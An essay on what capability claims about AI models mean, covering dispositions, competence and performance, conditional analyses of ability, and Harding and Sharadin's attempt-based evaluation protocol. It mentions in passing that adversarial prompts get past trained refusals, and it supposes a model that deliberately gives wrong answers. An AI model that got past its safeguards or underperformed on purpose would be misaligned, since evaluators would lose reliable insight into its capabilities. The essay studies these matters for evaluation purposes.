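# AI Capabilities as Dispositions

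## What a capability claim says about an AI system

To attribute a capability to an AI system is to say that it can do something, such as translate Finnish, find a bug or pass a bar exam. Developers publish such claims and regulators ask for them. Philosophers have argued about human abilities since the early twentieth century, and one old family of views ties abilities to dispositions. A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would behave under certain conditions. Sugar is soluble even when it is sitting dry in a cupboard, because it would dissolve in water. On a dispositional account of AI capabilities, "this system can translate Finnish" is likewise a claim about what the system would do if someone gave it Finnish text.

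Whether a capability claim is true, then, depends on the conditions it specifies. In an invented example, a developer tests whether a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can add two-digit numbers, using all 8,100 ordered pairs. When the prompt is a plain question ("What is 23 + 34?"), the model gives the right sum for 96% of the pairs. When the same numbers appear in a short story about apples, it gives the right sum for 31%. When the prompt presents the questions as part of an exam in progress, the model refuses every time, citing academic honesty.

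The first result supports answering "yes" and the second supports "no". The refusals are evidence of something, though it may have nothing to do with arithmetic. The developer already has the result for every pair but still lacks a definition of "can", so more tests of the same sort would not help much.

### How a language model produces an answer

The core of a language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program runs the function over enormous quantities of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the token that actually follows, and slightly adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Tokens are words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin describe the function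 as taking in a list of tokens and returning one score for every token in the vocabulary. The function does only this, and does not itself read or write text.

Other software does both. A tokenizer cuts the user's text into tokens. Once the function has scored the candidates for the next token, an inference procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, adds it to the list, and runs the function again on the longer list, until the answer is complete. The usual rule for the probabilities is

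pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. The procedure may then draw a token at random according to these probabilities (sampling), or it may always take the top one, which engineers call greedy decoding.

Temperature alone can change how well a model seems to add. Suppose that after "What is 23 + 34?" the model can output only three tokens: 57 with a score of 4, 56 with a score of 2, and 47 with a score of 1. It outputs 57 about 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 84% at 1, and 63% at 2. Under greedy decoding, it always outputs 57. The weights are the same in every case, so even the question "how often does this model get 23 + 34 right?" has no answer unless the sampling method is specified.

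The prompt is the text that goes into the model. Besides the user's question, it may contain instructions from the developer that the user never sees. A scaffold may also surround the model, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and filters may block some inputs or outputs.

Developers can also change the weights after the main training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In training from human feedback, people compare the model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer, and an automatic procedure shifts the weights to make outputs of that kind more probable. If people prefer refusals to answers on some topic, the model becomes more likely to refuse requests on that topic. A refusal is thus a string of tokens like any other, and does not by itself show what the same weights would produce under a different prompt. Harding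 and Sharadin note that adversarial prompts can draw answers from models that refuse the same requests under normal conditions.

The word "it" in "can it add?" also needs a fixed meaning, because the system has so many layers. If the invented model is given a calculator, the combined system may well score 100%, but that score is not evidence about the weights. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and count tokenizer, sampling, prompt and scaffold as background conditions, though they regard this as largely a matter of convention. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, also see no universally correct choice and ask only that evaluators state which one they have made. Here "the model" means the weights and their architecture, unless the text names something larger.

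### Dispositions and the simple conditional analysis

Fragility is the standard example of a disposition. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Philosophers call the blow the stimulus condition and the breaking the manifestation. The causal basis is the property of the glass, presumably something in its microstructure, that together with the blow causes the breaking. Some dispositions manifest only with a certain probability, and for these the basis and the stimulus together produce the chance of the manifestation. Any system that samples its outputs has dispositions of this kind.

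The terms apply fairly easily to the adding model. The stimulus condition is a request for a sum, the manifestation is the right sum, and the causal basis lies in the weights and architecture. Voudouris and colleagues insist that a disposition needs a causal basis, but they point out that one can find the level of difficulty at which a model starts to fail without knowing why it fails there, just as people could tell fragile things from sturdy ones before they could explain why glass breaks.

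The most direct way to define a disposition is the simple conditional analysis, which says that a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle (1949), Nelson Goodman (1954) and W. V. O. Quine (1960) as having explicitly held this view. The encyclopedia's *Gilbert Ryle* treats it as a fundamental misapprehension to think, as many readers have, that Ryle was a behaviourist who wanted to translate talk about minds into talk about behaviour.

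The word "would" lets the analysis cover cases that are never tested. Rudolf Carnap had earlier tried to do without it, using the rule that if a thing is put in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. That rule doesn't settle whether sugar that is never put in water is soluble. A test report has the same limit, since it records only what a model did when someone ran it. Capability claims go further and sometimes cover tasks that no one will ever run. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of dangerous abilities, where a full test would itself cause the harm.

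The simple analysis has well-known counterexamples, in which something interferes between stimulus and manifestation, and the typical response has been to amend it. For the adding model, a more basic problem is that "can add" does not specify its stimulus condition, and neither does "fragile". Striking surely counts as a stimulus for fragility, but according to the encyclopedia's entry on dispositions, it is unclear whether twisting and shaking do too. The entry therefore distinguishes everyday dispositional words from ascriptions that state both stimulus and manifestation, such as "disposed to break when struck".

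Stated that way, the invented case contains no contradiction, because the model is disposed, with high probability, to give the right sum when the prompt is a plain question but not when it is a story. Under this analysis, the model has as many further dispositions as there are prompts, temperatures and tools, and the analysis doesn't determine which one "can add" refers to. Philosophers commonly add that the stimulus must occur under standard conditions. People share a rough sense of what is standard for a glass but not for a language model, where the standard prompt is often just the one somebody wrote into the test.

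David Lewis's 1997 wording of the analysis, which *Extended Intelligence* (2022) reproduces, also specifies the time at which a thing has a disposition. If a developer changes a product's weights every few months but keeps its name, the product may gain and lose dispositions with each change.

### Competence and propensity

The failures on the apple stories could mean that the model lacks something it needs for addition, or that something about the stories keeps it from adding correctly. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity, from performance, which is what a creature or machine does when a situation calls on that capacity. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics, and the usual reference is *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error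 but still knows how to conjugate the verb. A monolingual English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence in the language.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) wants researchers to distinguish a machine's competence from its performance with the care that developmental psychologists take with infants. In his first example, babies drop their toys, which might suggest that they don't know unsupported things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. So psychologists used a test that needs no hands, a puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, and infants stared measurably longer at the floating ones. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing, as in his second example. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers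 tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

Some obstacles to showing a capability are specific to machines. An image classifier, for example, may have to choose from a fixed list of labels where a person could say anything. Harding and Sharadin list several ways to raise a language model's scores without changing its weights: worked examples in the prompt, a request for step-by-step reasoning, a different sampling procedure, and in one case a different way of splitting the input into tokens. In their view, the capability stays the same in such cases and only the method of eliciting it changes.

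This explanation needs a limit, because if every failure can be attributed to an obstacle to performance, no failure is evidence that a capability is missing. Firestone grants that the theoretical status of the distinction between competence and performance is still in dispute. The work with infants and with Nim was informative because the researchers first identified the obstacle, the infants' hands or Nim's vocal tract, and then used a test that didn't depend on it. Rewriting the apple stories until the system gets the sums right gives weaker evidence, unless the tester already had reason to think the wording was the obstacle.

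Success on a test can also be misleading evidence of a capability. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists some of the ways a system can reach a right answer: robust reasoning, a memorised pattern, a search with tools, or a lucky association. The developer who tested all 8,100 pairs can mostly rule out luck, but a system that had memorised a table of sums would also pass.

The exam prompt raises the separate matter of propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) puts the contrast informally: a capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. The pairing is older than AI, and Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* has a section headed "Mental Capacities and Tendencies". Voudouris and colleagues make the contrast more exact by treating both as dispositions that differ in which features of the situation change the probability of the behaviour. A capability varies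 with the demands of the task, such as the number of digits or steps, while a propensity varies with incentives, such as whether the user offers a moral justification or whether there are signs of monitoring. The exam wording doesn't make 23 + 34 any harder, so on this account a refusal there is a matter of propensity.

A test score doesn't separate an AI system's capabilities from its propensities, because a refusal and a wrong sum both count as a miss. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but still fails because its propensities distort its decisions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* reports that propensities made a difference on TimeQA and MentalQA, question sets in which half the questions have no answer in the supplied passage. A system inclined to answer anyway will do badly on that half, however well it reads.

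### Three readings of "can"

The plain question and the apple stories still give different results when refusals are set aside as a matter of propensity. Suppose s(B) is the share of tasks on which a model succeeds under background conditions B, which are everything in the test setup other than the model's weights. "The model can do X" then has at least three readings.

A capability claim can be about typical performance, which is the average of s(B) over the conditions of ordinary use. If 20% of requests for sums are plain questions, 70% are inside stories and 10% are exam questions, the invented model succeeds about 41% of the time, and most people would say it cannot add reliably.

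A claim about *best-case performance* concerns the highest s(B) found by searching a stated range of conditions. Across the three prompts, the highest is 96%, so on this reading the model can add.

A capability claim can also be read as covering performance under any elicitation at all. On this reading, the claim is true if there are any conditions, known or unknown, under which the model reliably succeeds. Harding and Sharadin call this the "orthodox" analysis and suggest that machine-learning practitioners work with it. The widest form of this reading also allows light further training. This goes beyond the analysis Harding and Sharadin describe, because they identify a model by its parameters, so by their definition fine-tuning produces a different model.

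The last two readings agree about addition but differ in other cases. Suppose a tester tries forty prompts for multiplying three-digit numbers, and the best one gets 12% of the answers right. Someone then fine-tunes the model on a few hundred examples, and its accuracy rises to 90%. The original model could not multiply on a best-case reading limited to prompts, but it could on the widest reading. It is hard to tell whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the few hundred examples.

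Each reading has drawbacks. Customers want to know a system's typical performance, but this changes when the customers change, even if the model's weights stay the same. An average also hides which conditions lowered the score. Voudouris and colleagues compare benchmark averages to dipping eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, into a cup of tea, finding that five react, and announcing a temperature of 62.5%. A best-case figure depends on how hard the tester looked, so it is only a lower bound on what a longer search might find.

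The widest reading, on which a model can do something if it succeeds under some conditions, avoids that dependence. But on this reading, no finite series of failures can establish that a model cannot do something. The reading could also count a model as capable of nearly anything. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from tasks to inputs, including one that works out the sum and writes it into the prompt. A usable version has to restrict the conditions to exclude that kind of help.

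The purpose of the claim matters too. A figure for typical performance is enough for someone buying a bookkeeping assistant. But for harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, Harding and Sharadin say that a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how to read a capability claim. One clear thought experiment can refute a definition of ability, though it cannot show what any actual model would do. How speakers use "can" shows what a listener will understand by a capability claim. Probability theory can test whether "succeeds in most cases" has a definite meaning before anyone specifies how to count the cases. Controlled experiments, especially those in which researchers hide a capability in a model and then search for it, can help settle whether elicitation uncovers a capability or creates one. Comparisons of bare weights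 with tool-using systems bear on which of them has the capability, and evaluators' practice shows which reading the published numbers are based on.

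## Test cases for the view that ability is success if one tries

When the simple conditional analysis is applied to people, an act of will usually plays the part of the blow that breaks the glass. On this view, a person can do X if and only if she would do X if she tried to. Some versions use "chose" or "intended" instead of "tried".

David Hume gave an early version in 1748, when he defined liberty as a power of acting or not acting according to what the will determines. G. E. Moore used the idea in *Ethics* (1912) to address a worry about free will. If determinism is true, earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including people's decisions, so it seems that nobody could ever have done anything except what she did. Moore answered that "she could have stayed" may mean only "she would have stayed if she had chosen to". That can be true in a deterministic world,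 because it describes what would have followed from a different choice, whether or not that choice could have come about.

The analysis also gets most ordinary cases right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), even people who think it is false need to explain why it comes so close to being true.

The view that ability is success if one tries handles luck better than its main rival, on which a person can do whatever the facts about her and her situation leave possible. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) imagine a small child, Susie, who wants to take her parent's turn at darts and says she can hit the bullseye. She has never got a dart to stick in the board, but it is still possible that she hits the bullseye, so her claim is true on the rival view. Restricting the rival view to normal situations doesn't fix this, because it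 would be just as abnormal for Susie to say "The world is everything that is the case", which she plainly can say. The conditional view separates the two cases because she would say the sentence if she tried, but nobody could count on her hitting the bullseye if she tried.

Harding and Sharadin see the any-elicitation reading of AI capabilities as a version of this rival that also requires reliability. This gives some reason to want the conditional analysis to work for models too.

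### The missed putt

The first of the analysis's two claims is that anyone who can do X would do X if she tried. In a 1956 lecture, J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a very short putt that he could have holed. The golfer tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed the putt if he had tried. But a good golfer who misses one short putt still has the ability to hole short putts, so success if one tries is not necessary for ability.

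One defence is that the golfer lacked only the specific ability to hole that putt there and then, and kept the general ability to hole putts like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply depends on the distinction between the two kinds of ability. The reply saves the analysis by narrowing it to specific abilities, which makes the analysis much less useful for AI, because the capabilities that Harding and Sharadin set out to define are general and not tied to a particular time.

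The other defence is to add "typically" or "reliably". A person can do X if, in a large enough share of normal situations, she would do X if she tried. Mandelkern and colleagues say something similar about the basketball player Stephen Curry. He may miss a hard three-point shot more often than he makes it, but "He can make this kind of shot" is still true, because how large the share must be depends on the context, and for a risky shot half may be enough.

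The view needs this repair to apply to any model that samples its outputs. Even a model that adds well will sometimes output a wrong sum, and one wrong sum is no better evidence of inability than Austin's missed putt. But the repair doesn't specify how large the share must be or which situations count as normal. People also sometimes ask about abilities in unusual situations. An officer who asks whether a bridge can hold a company marching in step is asking about an unusual load, and many safety questions about AI also concern unusual situations.

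### An agent who cannot try

Roderick Chisholm (1964) and Keith Lehrer (1968) attacked the second claim, that anyone who would do X if she tried can do X. In Lehrer's example, someone offers him a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose to, so he is unable to take one. Vetter mentions a simpler case in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, in which a coma patient would move her arm if she tried but cannot try.

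The inference from "she would if she tried" to "she can" fails because it needs the further premise that she can try. Adding that premise to the definition brings back the word "can", which the definition was supposed to explain. Applying the analysis again to "she can try" doesn't help, because it gives "she would try if she tried to try".

Donald Davidson (1973) concluded that the condition must not contain a verb of action, or anything else about which one can ask "but can she do it?". In his version, a person can do X intentionally if she would do X given beliefs and desires that make it reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the phobia in Lehrer's example may prevent the desire as well as the choice, in which case the example also counts against Davidson's version.

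A defender can also question the example. Mandelkern and colleagues are not fully convinced that someone with such a phobia would take the candy if he tried. Or a defender can limit the analysis to non-psychological ability, which Lehrer's man has. But ordinary talk of ability seems to include psychological ability too, so the limited analysis would leave out part of what it was meant to explain.

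For AI, giving up that part may be reasonable. The invented model that refuses to do sums in an exam is somewhat like Lehrer's man, at least if its training has made refusal practically certain. But an evaluator worried about misuse wants to know what would happen if the refusals stopped, so she needs to count the model as able to do the sums, even if it is wrong to say that the man can take the candy.

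### A dancer who must not try

A nervous dancer dances well in her kitchen when a song comes on, but stiffens and loses the beat whenever she tries to dance. She can dance, but she would not dance if she tried. Like the putt, this is a counterexample to the first claim, but here adding "typically" doesn't help, because she fails every time she tries.

Vetter describes several abilities that people may fail to exercise when they try. Some people move or sing gracefully until they try to repeat it. A very good poet may sit at her desk for days without result, and then the poem may come to her while she washes the dishes. Certain movements in a dance are possible only as part of the whole, so a dancer who wants to make one of them has to start the dance again. These cases differ from things people merely happen to do without trying, such as scratching their noses. Someone who scratches her nose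 absent-mindedly would also manage it if she tried, so she fits the analysis, although the analysis misdescribes what she did.

Michael Fara (2008), who holds that an ability is a disposition to do something when one tries, replies that trying can be indirect. He cannot will himself to sleep, but he can try by closing his eyes and doing long division in his head, which often works. Similarly, the dancer could try to dance by turning on the radio.

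Vetter answers that this makes ability far too easy to have. A person who cannot swim can put herself in circumstances that favour swimming by taking lessons. Vetter cannot jump three metres high, but she could get on a trampoline. If these steps count as trying, the account ascribes to people abilities they don't have and at best could acquire. Anyone who counts fine-tuning as a way of eliciting a capability faces the same objection, since training a model on a few hundred worked examples of multiplication seems similar to giving a person swimming lessons.

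Fara's move from conditionals to dispositions helps with the golfer case, since something can block a disposition without removing it. But Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that the new view keeps some of the conditional analysis's problems and adds others. They conclude that abilities differ from dispositions in ways that defeat any dispositional account.

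### Trying to do something else

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but no longer require that the agent try to do X itself. Their act-conditional analysis says:

S can do X if and only if there is some action B, practically available to S, such that if S tried to do B, S would do X.

The dancer now passes, because B can be following the song. A good golfer who aims to the left of a tree and misses because of a freak gust was still able to make the shot if he would have made it by aiming to the right. A poor golfer would probably have missed either way. Susie still doesn't clearly pass, because nothing she could try would definitely put the dart in the bullseye.

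The analysis depends heavily on what counts as "practically available". In one of the paper's examples, Lizzie is in a falling plane, facing a console with a hundred buttons. One of them, say the seventh, turns on the autopilot, and the others ignite the fuel. She can press the seventh button, and if she tried to, the autopilot would come on. If pressing it counts as available, the analysis implies that she can turn on the autopilot, but the crew would be right to blame her for saying so. Mandelkern and colleagues therefore suggest that B is normally available only if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing X or of not doing X, which requires her to know that it is one. They also allow an objective reading, relative to all the facts, on which a bystander can truly say that Lizzie can turn on the autopilot and just has to press the seventh button.

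A prompt that gets the right answer out of a model is a little like that button. Someone who has found the prompt can truly say that the model can do the task if asked in the right way, while a customer who hasn't found it may get nothing useful. Lizzie presses the button herself, but a model usually doesn't choose its own prompt, so the knowledge that matters is the prompter's. The any-elicitation reading of "can" is close to the bystander's reading.

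Lehrer's candy case is the harder test. If taking a piece counts as available, the analysis wrongly says that the man can take one, since he would take one if he tried. Mandelkern and colleagues reply that it isn't available, because someone with his phobia could not reasonably decide to take one. That reply works for Lehrer's original case, but not if the man doesn't know about his phobia. He might then reasonably decide to take a piece, knowing that this is a way of getting candy, and be unable to bring himself to reach for it. Taking a piece would still be available to him by the suggested standard.

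For this version to be right, "available" has to mean something like "he can bring himself to try it", which is the notion that Lehrer's example showed was missing. Mandelkern and colleagues say that they want to elucidate ability and do not claim to reduce it to something else, and this may be enough for an account of how people use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it incomplete as a theory of what ability is, because it doesn't say what makes an action available to one person and not to another.

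Other philosophers have looked for accounts of ability that don't mention trying. *Abilities and Success* (2019), which builds on the act-conditional analysis, replaces "if S tries it" with "if S does it". *Ability and Possibility* returns to the possibility view and argues that ability statements are ambiguous. On one reading, an accidental success is enough, so Susie can hit the bullseye, while the other reading requires more, and the context restricts what counts as performing the act. Vetter considers the proposal that an ability to do X is a disposition to do X successfully whenever one does X at all. The dancer meets this condition, since she dances well when she dances. But Vetter rejects this account too, and it fits awkwardly with activities like doodling, which seem to have no standard of success.

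### What would count as trying for a model?

A language model has no obvious equivalent of trying, because it computes its scores the same way whether it outputs a correct sum, a wrong sum or a refusal.

People say that an elevator can carry three thousand pounds, even though elevators don't try to do anything. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that in such cases somebody else does the trying. The elevator would carry the weight for enough normal operators if they loaded it and pressed "up". For a language model, the operator would be the user, so the model's capabilities would depend on what normal users would think of typing. This approach also conflates the claim that a model can do something with the claim that a person can do it by using the model, which Harding and Sharadin distinguish. And it doesn't work for everything without a mind, since an asteroid can cause a mass extinction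 whether or not anyone is in a position to try anything with it.

One option is to deny that models have abilities in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents and says that objects have dispositions and other powers. If models are not agents, their capabilities are powers of some other kind, and the cases of the golfer, the candy and the dancer do not directly apply to them. But regulators will still ask what a system can do, and that question needs an answer whatever the power is called. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models are agents. They borrow from the theory of human ability because people use the same words for artefacts as for human beings.

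A second option is to keep the conditional and find a behavioural substitute for trying. This is roughly what Harding and Sharadin do when they say that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (their quotation marks). The substitute has to allow for failed attempts, or the condition would be trivial. It also has to allow for a model not attempting a task it is given, or a refusal would count as a failed attempt. A model that deliberately gave wrong answers would be especially hard to classify, because it might look from the outside as if it were trying and failing.

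The third option is to drop the condition about trying and measure how often the model succeeds over some range of prompts and settings. The evaluator then doesn't have to decide what trying is. But the exam refusals count as misses again, unless she leaves exam prompts out of the range. If she leaves them out on the grounds that the model isn't trying to add when it refuses, she is relying on the condition again.

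## A conditional analysis for machine learning models

Harding and Sharadin keep the condition about trying but replace trying with something an evaluator can test for. Their paper defines capability and gives a procedure for applying the definition, but reports no experiments. It appeared as a preprint in 2024, and the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* accepted it for publication.

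### The orthodox view and coincidental success

The conditional analysis starts from the orthodox view that a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some background conditions. To apply this view, an evaluator first has to decide what the tasks are and what counts as success. For two-digit addition, each task is a pair of numbers, and success is an output equal to their sum.

Machine-learning papers still define capability in similar terms. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. Both definitions are narrower than the orthodox view because they exclude what a model would do under unspecified conditions. But they cover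 only whether the model succeeds, not what it was doing when it succeeded.

The orthodox view meets two of the three requirements that Harding and Sharadin set for an account of capability. One of the two is reliability. They imagine a model named UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random with equal probability. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, it will follow "What is 23 + 34?" with "57" about once in 50,000 runs, and in some extremely rare run it will output a flawless proof. If a single success were enough for capability, UNIFORM could do nearly everything. Because the orthodox view requires a model to succeed reliably, it implies that UNIFORM can do hardly anything, which is what Harding and Sharadin think.

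The orthodox view also distinguishes competence from performance. If Kevin, the paper's example of an expert on Ming vases, misjudges a forgery in a badly lit room, an evaluator can look for better conditions before concluding that he lacks the ability.

The orthodox view fails the remaining requirement, non-coincidence, which is that accidental successes should not count as evidence of a capability. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is the right sum, but nobody would conclude that it can add. The same goes for a model that is told to output a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to output 57.

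Coincidences can also be perfectly reliable. If every forgery that Kevin sees is in worse condition than every real vase, he can get full marks by sorting the vases by wear. Harding and Sharadin give a real case from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen showed in 2019 that BERT, an early language model from Google, owed much of its high score to shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. Under that rule, "the lawyer thanked the judge" would imply "the judge thanked the lawyer". BERT did worse when the researchers tested it on items for which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

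Memorised test data creates the same problem. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised the Tübingen pairs, a standard set of questions about which of two things causes the other, so its correct answers were weak evidence that it could reason about causes.

Memorising answers doesn't always rule out a capability, though. For Harding and Sharadin, a shortcut rules one out only if it would give a different result from the real skill in some possible case. A model that had memorised all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers would thus count as able to add two-digit numbers, but not whole numbers in general, because it would fail on three-digit numbers.

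### The definition and its test

To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin add a condition to the orthodox view:

A model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions under which, across tasks, it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at X.

"Directed at X" replaces "trying" in the older analysis, and they say it doesn't matter whether it counts as trying. They judge an explanation of what the model was doing by its predictions about slightly different cases. If the model was adding, then giving it numbers with a different sum should change its output, but rewording the question should not.

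Under their test, an output is directed at X if it changes when someone changes the input in ways relevant to X, and stays the same when the changes are irrelevant. For "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" is an irrelevant one. The model with instructions to output 57 fails, since it still outputs 57 when the 23 becomes a 24. The model that picks a random number from 50 to 60 will probably fail when the plus sign becomes the word "plus", because it has only a one in eleven chance of picking 57 again.

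An output can pass this test and still be wrong. A model that never carries when adding would answer 27 + 35 with 52 however the user phrased the question, and 28 + 35 with 53, so it counts as trying to add and failing.

Taken literally, the test is too strict in some cases. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 changes both numbers but not the sum, so a model that adds correctly will not change its output. The evaluator should therefore use only changes that alter the right answer. A model can also fail the test because of sampling. The model in the earlier temperature example outputs 57 about 84% of the time at a temperature of 1, so it would output 57 for five rewordings in a row only a little over 40% of the time. The evaluator could avoid this by comparing the most frequent output for each wording.

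The test is also too loose. Suppose a model multiplies whenever the input contains a plus sign. It outputs 782 for 23 + 34 and 816 for 24 + 34, under any wording, so it passes the test for trying to add. The definition handles this case better because it relies on the best explanation. Changing 23 to 24 raises the output by 34, as multiplication would, whereas addition would raise it by 1. The evaluator therefore has to look at how the output changes as well as whether it changes.

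### The protocol, with 200 sums

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a protocol with five steps:

1. Choose what counts as a task and as success, and generate many tasks.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each set.
3. Run the model on every task and record the outputs.
4. Apply a test for attempts, registered in advance, and discard every output that fails it.
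5. Check how reliably the model succeeds among the remaining outputs. If it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. If there is no such set, it doesn't.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 sums on an invented homework website. Of the 200 outputs, 120 pass the test for attempts, and 114 of those are right. The other 80 are refusals and general advice about studying, and none of them contains the right sum. The model is right in 95% of its attempts but on only 57% of the sums. The two figures are related as follows:

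share of all tasks solved = share attempted × share of attempts that succeed,

which here is 0.57 = 0.60 × 0.95. An ordinary benchmark would report the 57%. The protocol uses the 95%, and on that basis most people would say that the model can add.

### Refusals and prompts

On this account, a refusal doesn't count as a failed attempt. If the model declines to do homework when asked for 23 + 34, it will also decline when asked for 24 + 34. Its output doesn't depend on the numbers, so the evaluator discards it.

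Harding and Sharadin apply the same idea to training from human feedback. They argue that, for most capabilities, such training lowers the share of tasks that a model attempts but leaves its success rate on attempts unchanged. A model trained this way tries to produce hate speech far less often, but when it tries, it succeeds as often as before. They point out that the training changes the weights relatively little and that some prompts still get past the refusals.

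The share attempted also matters, and they recommend reporting it when the question is what a model will do in practice. Experiments in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* support this, since considering propensities as well as capabilities improved predictions of how well systems would perform. A buyer of the homework model, for example, needs to know both the 60% and the 95%.

The two shares also help to explain why some prompts work better than others. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question, and chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning step by step. According to Harding and Sharadin, solved examples work partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while chain of thought raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. With invented numbers, the results for the 200 sums might look like this:

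| Prompt | Attempts | Right | Right, as share of attempts | Right, as share of all sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 114 | 95% | 57% |
| With solved examples | 190 | 180 | 95% | 90% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 120 | 118 | 98% | 59% |

In practice, solved examples could both lead a model to attempt sums it would otherwise have refused and improve its attempts. A request for step-by-step working could do the same. Harding and Sharadin don't measure how much each effect contributes, but an evaluator could use their test to find out.

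Harding and Sharadin also recommend comparing models under whatever conditions suit each one best, even if every model then gets a different prompt. Percy Liang and colleagues did the opposite in HELM, a large 2022 comparison of language models. They gave all the models the same prompts, partly because they considered prompts a matter of user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin answer that a claim about a model is different from a claim about its users, and that a shared prompt may hold one model back more than another. Their recommendation amounts to reading "can" as what a model does in the best case, among cases where it attempts the task. A company that spends a month on prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's will therefore bias the comparison towards its own.

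### What the discarded outputs hide

Discarding 80 outputs doesn't distort the score if the model would have done equally well on those sums. But suppose half of the 200 sums involve carrying. The model attempts all 100 sums without carrying and gets 98 right, but it attempts only 20 of the sums with carrying and gets 16 right. The total is still 114 out of 120, or 95%, but most of the sums counted are the easy ones. If the model had attempted all 200, its score could have been anywhere from 57% to 97%, depending on how many of the other 80 it got right.

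Harding and Sharadin recognize part of this problem. They say that the evidence weakens as the evaluator discards more outputs, and they warn against claims about areas in which a model attempts only a narrow range of tasks. Small samples alone would justify the warning, since a model that adds correctly 61% of the time will get six out of six attempts right about once in twenty tests. But the evaluator also has to break down the attempts by difficulty to find out whether only the easy tasks remain.

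The test for attempts can make the problem worse. A model that can't do a sum may give different wrong answers when the question is reworded in ways that don't matter. Because these answers are unstable, they don't count as attempts, and the evaluator discards them along with the refusals. Suppose a model has stable, correct answers to half of the sums and guesses at the rest. Nearly all of the outputs that count as attempts will then be right, and the model will look almost perfect at addition. Under this test, failed attempts are mostly consistent errors, like the forgotten carry.

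An alternative is to intervene before the model answers instead of discarding outputs afterwards. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, does something similar for tasks that depend on earlier steps. It defines a model's "natural capability" as its success rate when it gets no help with those steps. Its "intrinsic capability" is

P(success | do(earlier steps correct)),

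where "do" means that the testers supply the correct earlier steps themselves. They don't just select the cases in which the model happened to get those steps right. For refusals, the equivalent would be a prompt that gets the model to attempt nearly everything. The prompt with solved examples in the table leaves only ten sums unattempted, so under that prompt the possible scores range only from 90% to 95%.

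### Prompts that contain the answer

The definition still requires success under only *some* background conditions, so it has to exclude prompts that contain the answer. For example, a program could work out each sum and put "Hint: the answer is 57" before the question. Harding and Sharadin argue that the condition about trying excludes such prompts, because a model that repeats the hint isn't trying to add.

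Whether their test gives this result depends on what the evaluator changes. If she changes 23 to 24 in the finished prompt and leaves the hint alone, the model still outputs 57, which shows that it was copying. If she changes the numbers and reruns the program, the hint and the output both become 58, which looks like an attempt to add. She should clearly use the finished prompt. But Harding and Sharadin also say that testers should use only inputs of the kind the model will receive in deployment, and if the hints there are always right, a prompt with a wrong hint is not such an input. They could accept that the model can add in that deployment, since they say the same of a model that has memorised every question it will receive, but the claim would then no longer be about what the model can do in general.

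They concede that ruling out unsuitable conditions takes work, especially when a developer keeps its training data private and testers have to guess what the model has memorised. The negative half of step 5 is also still as hard to establish as it was on the orthodox view.

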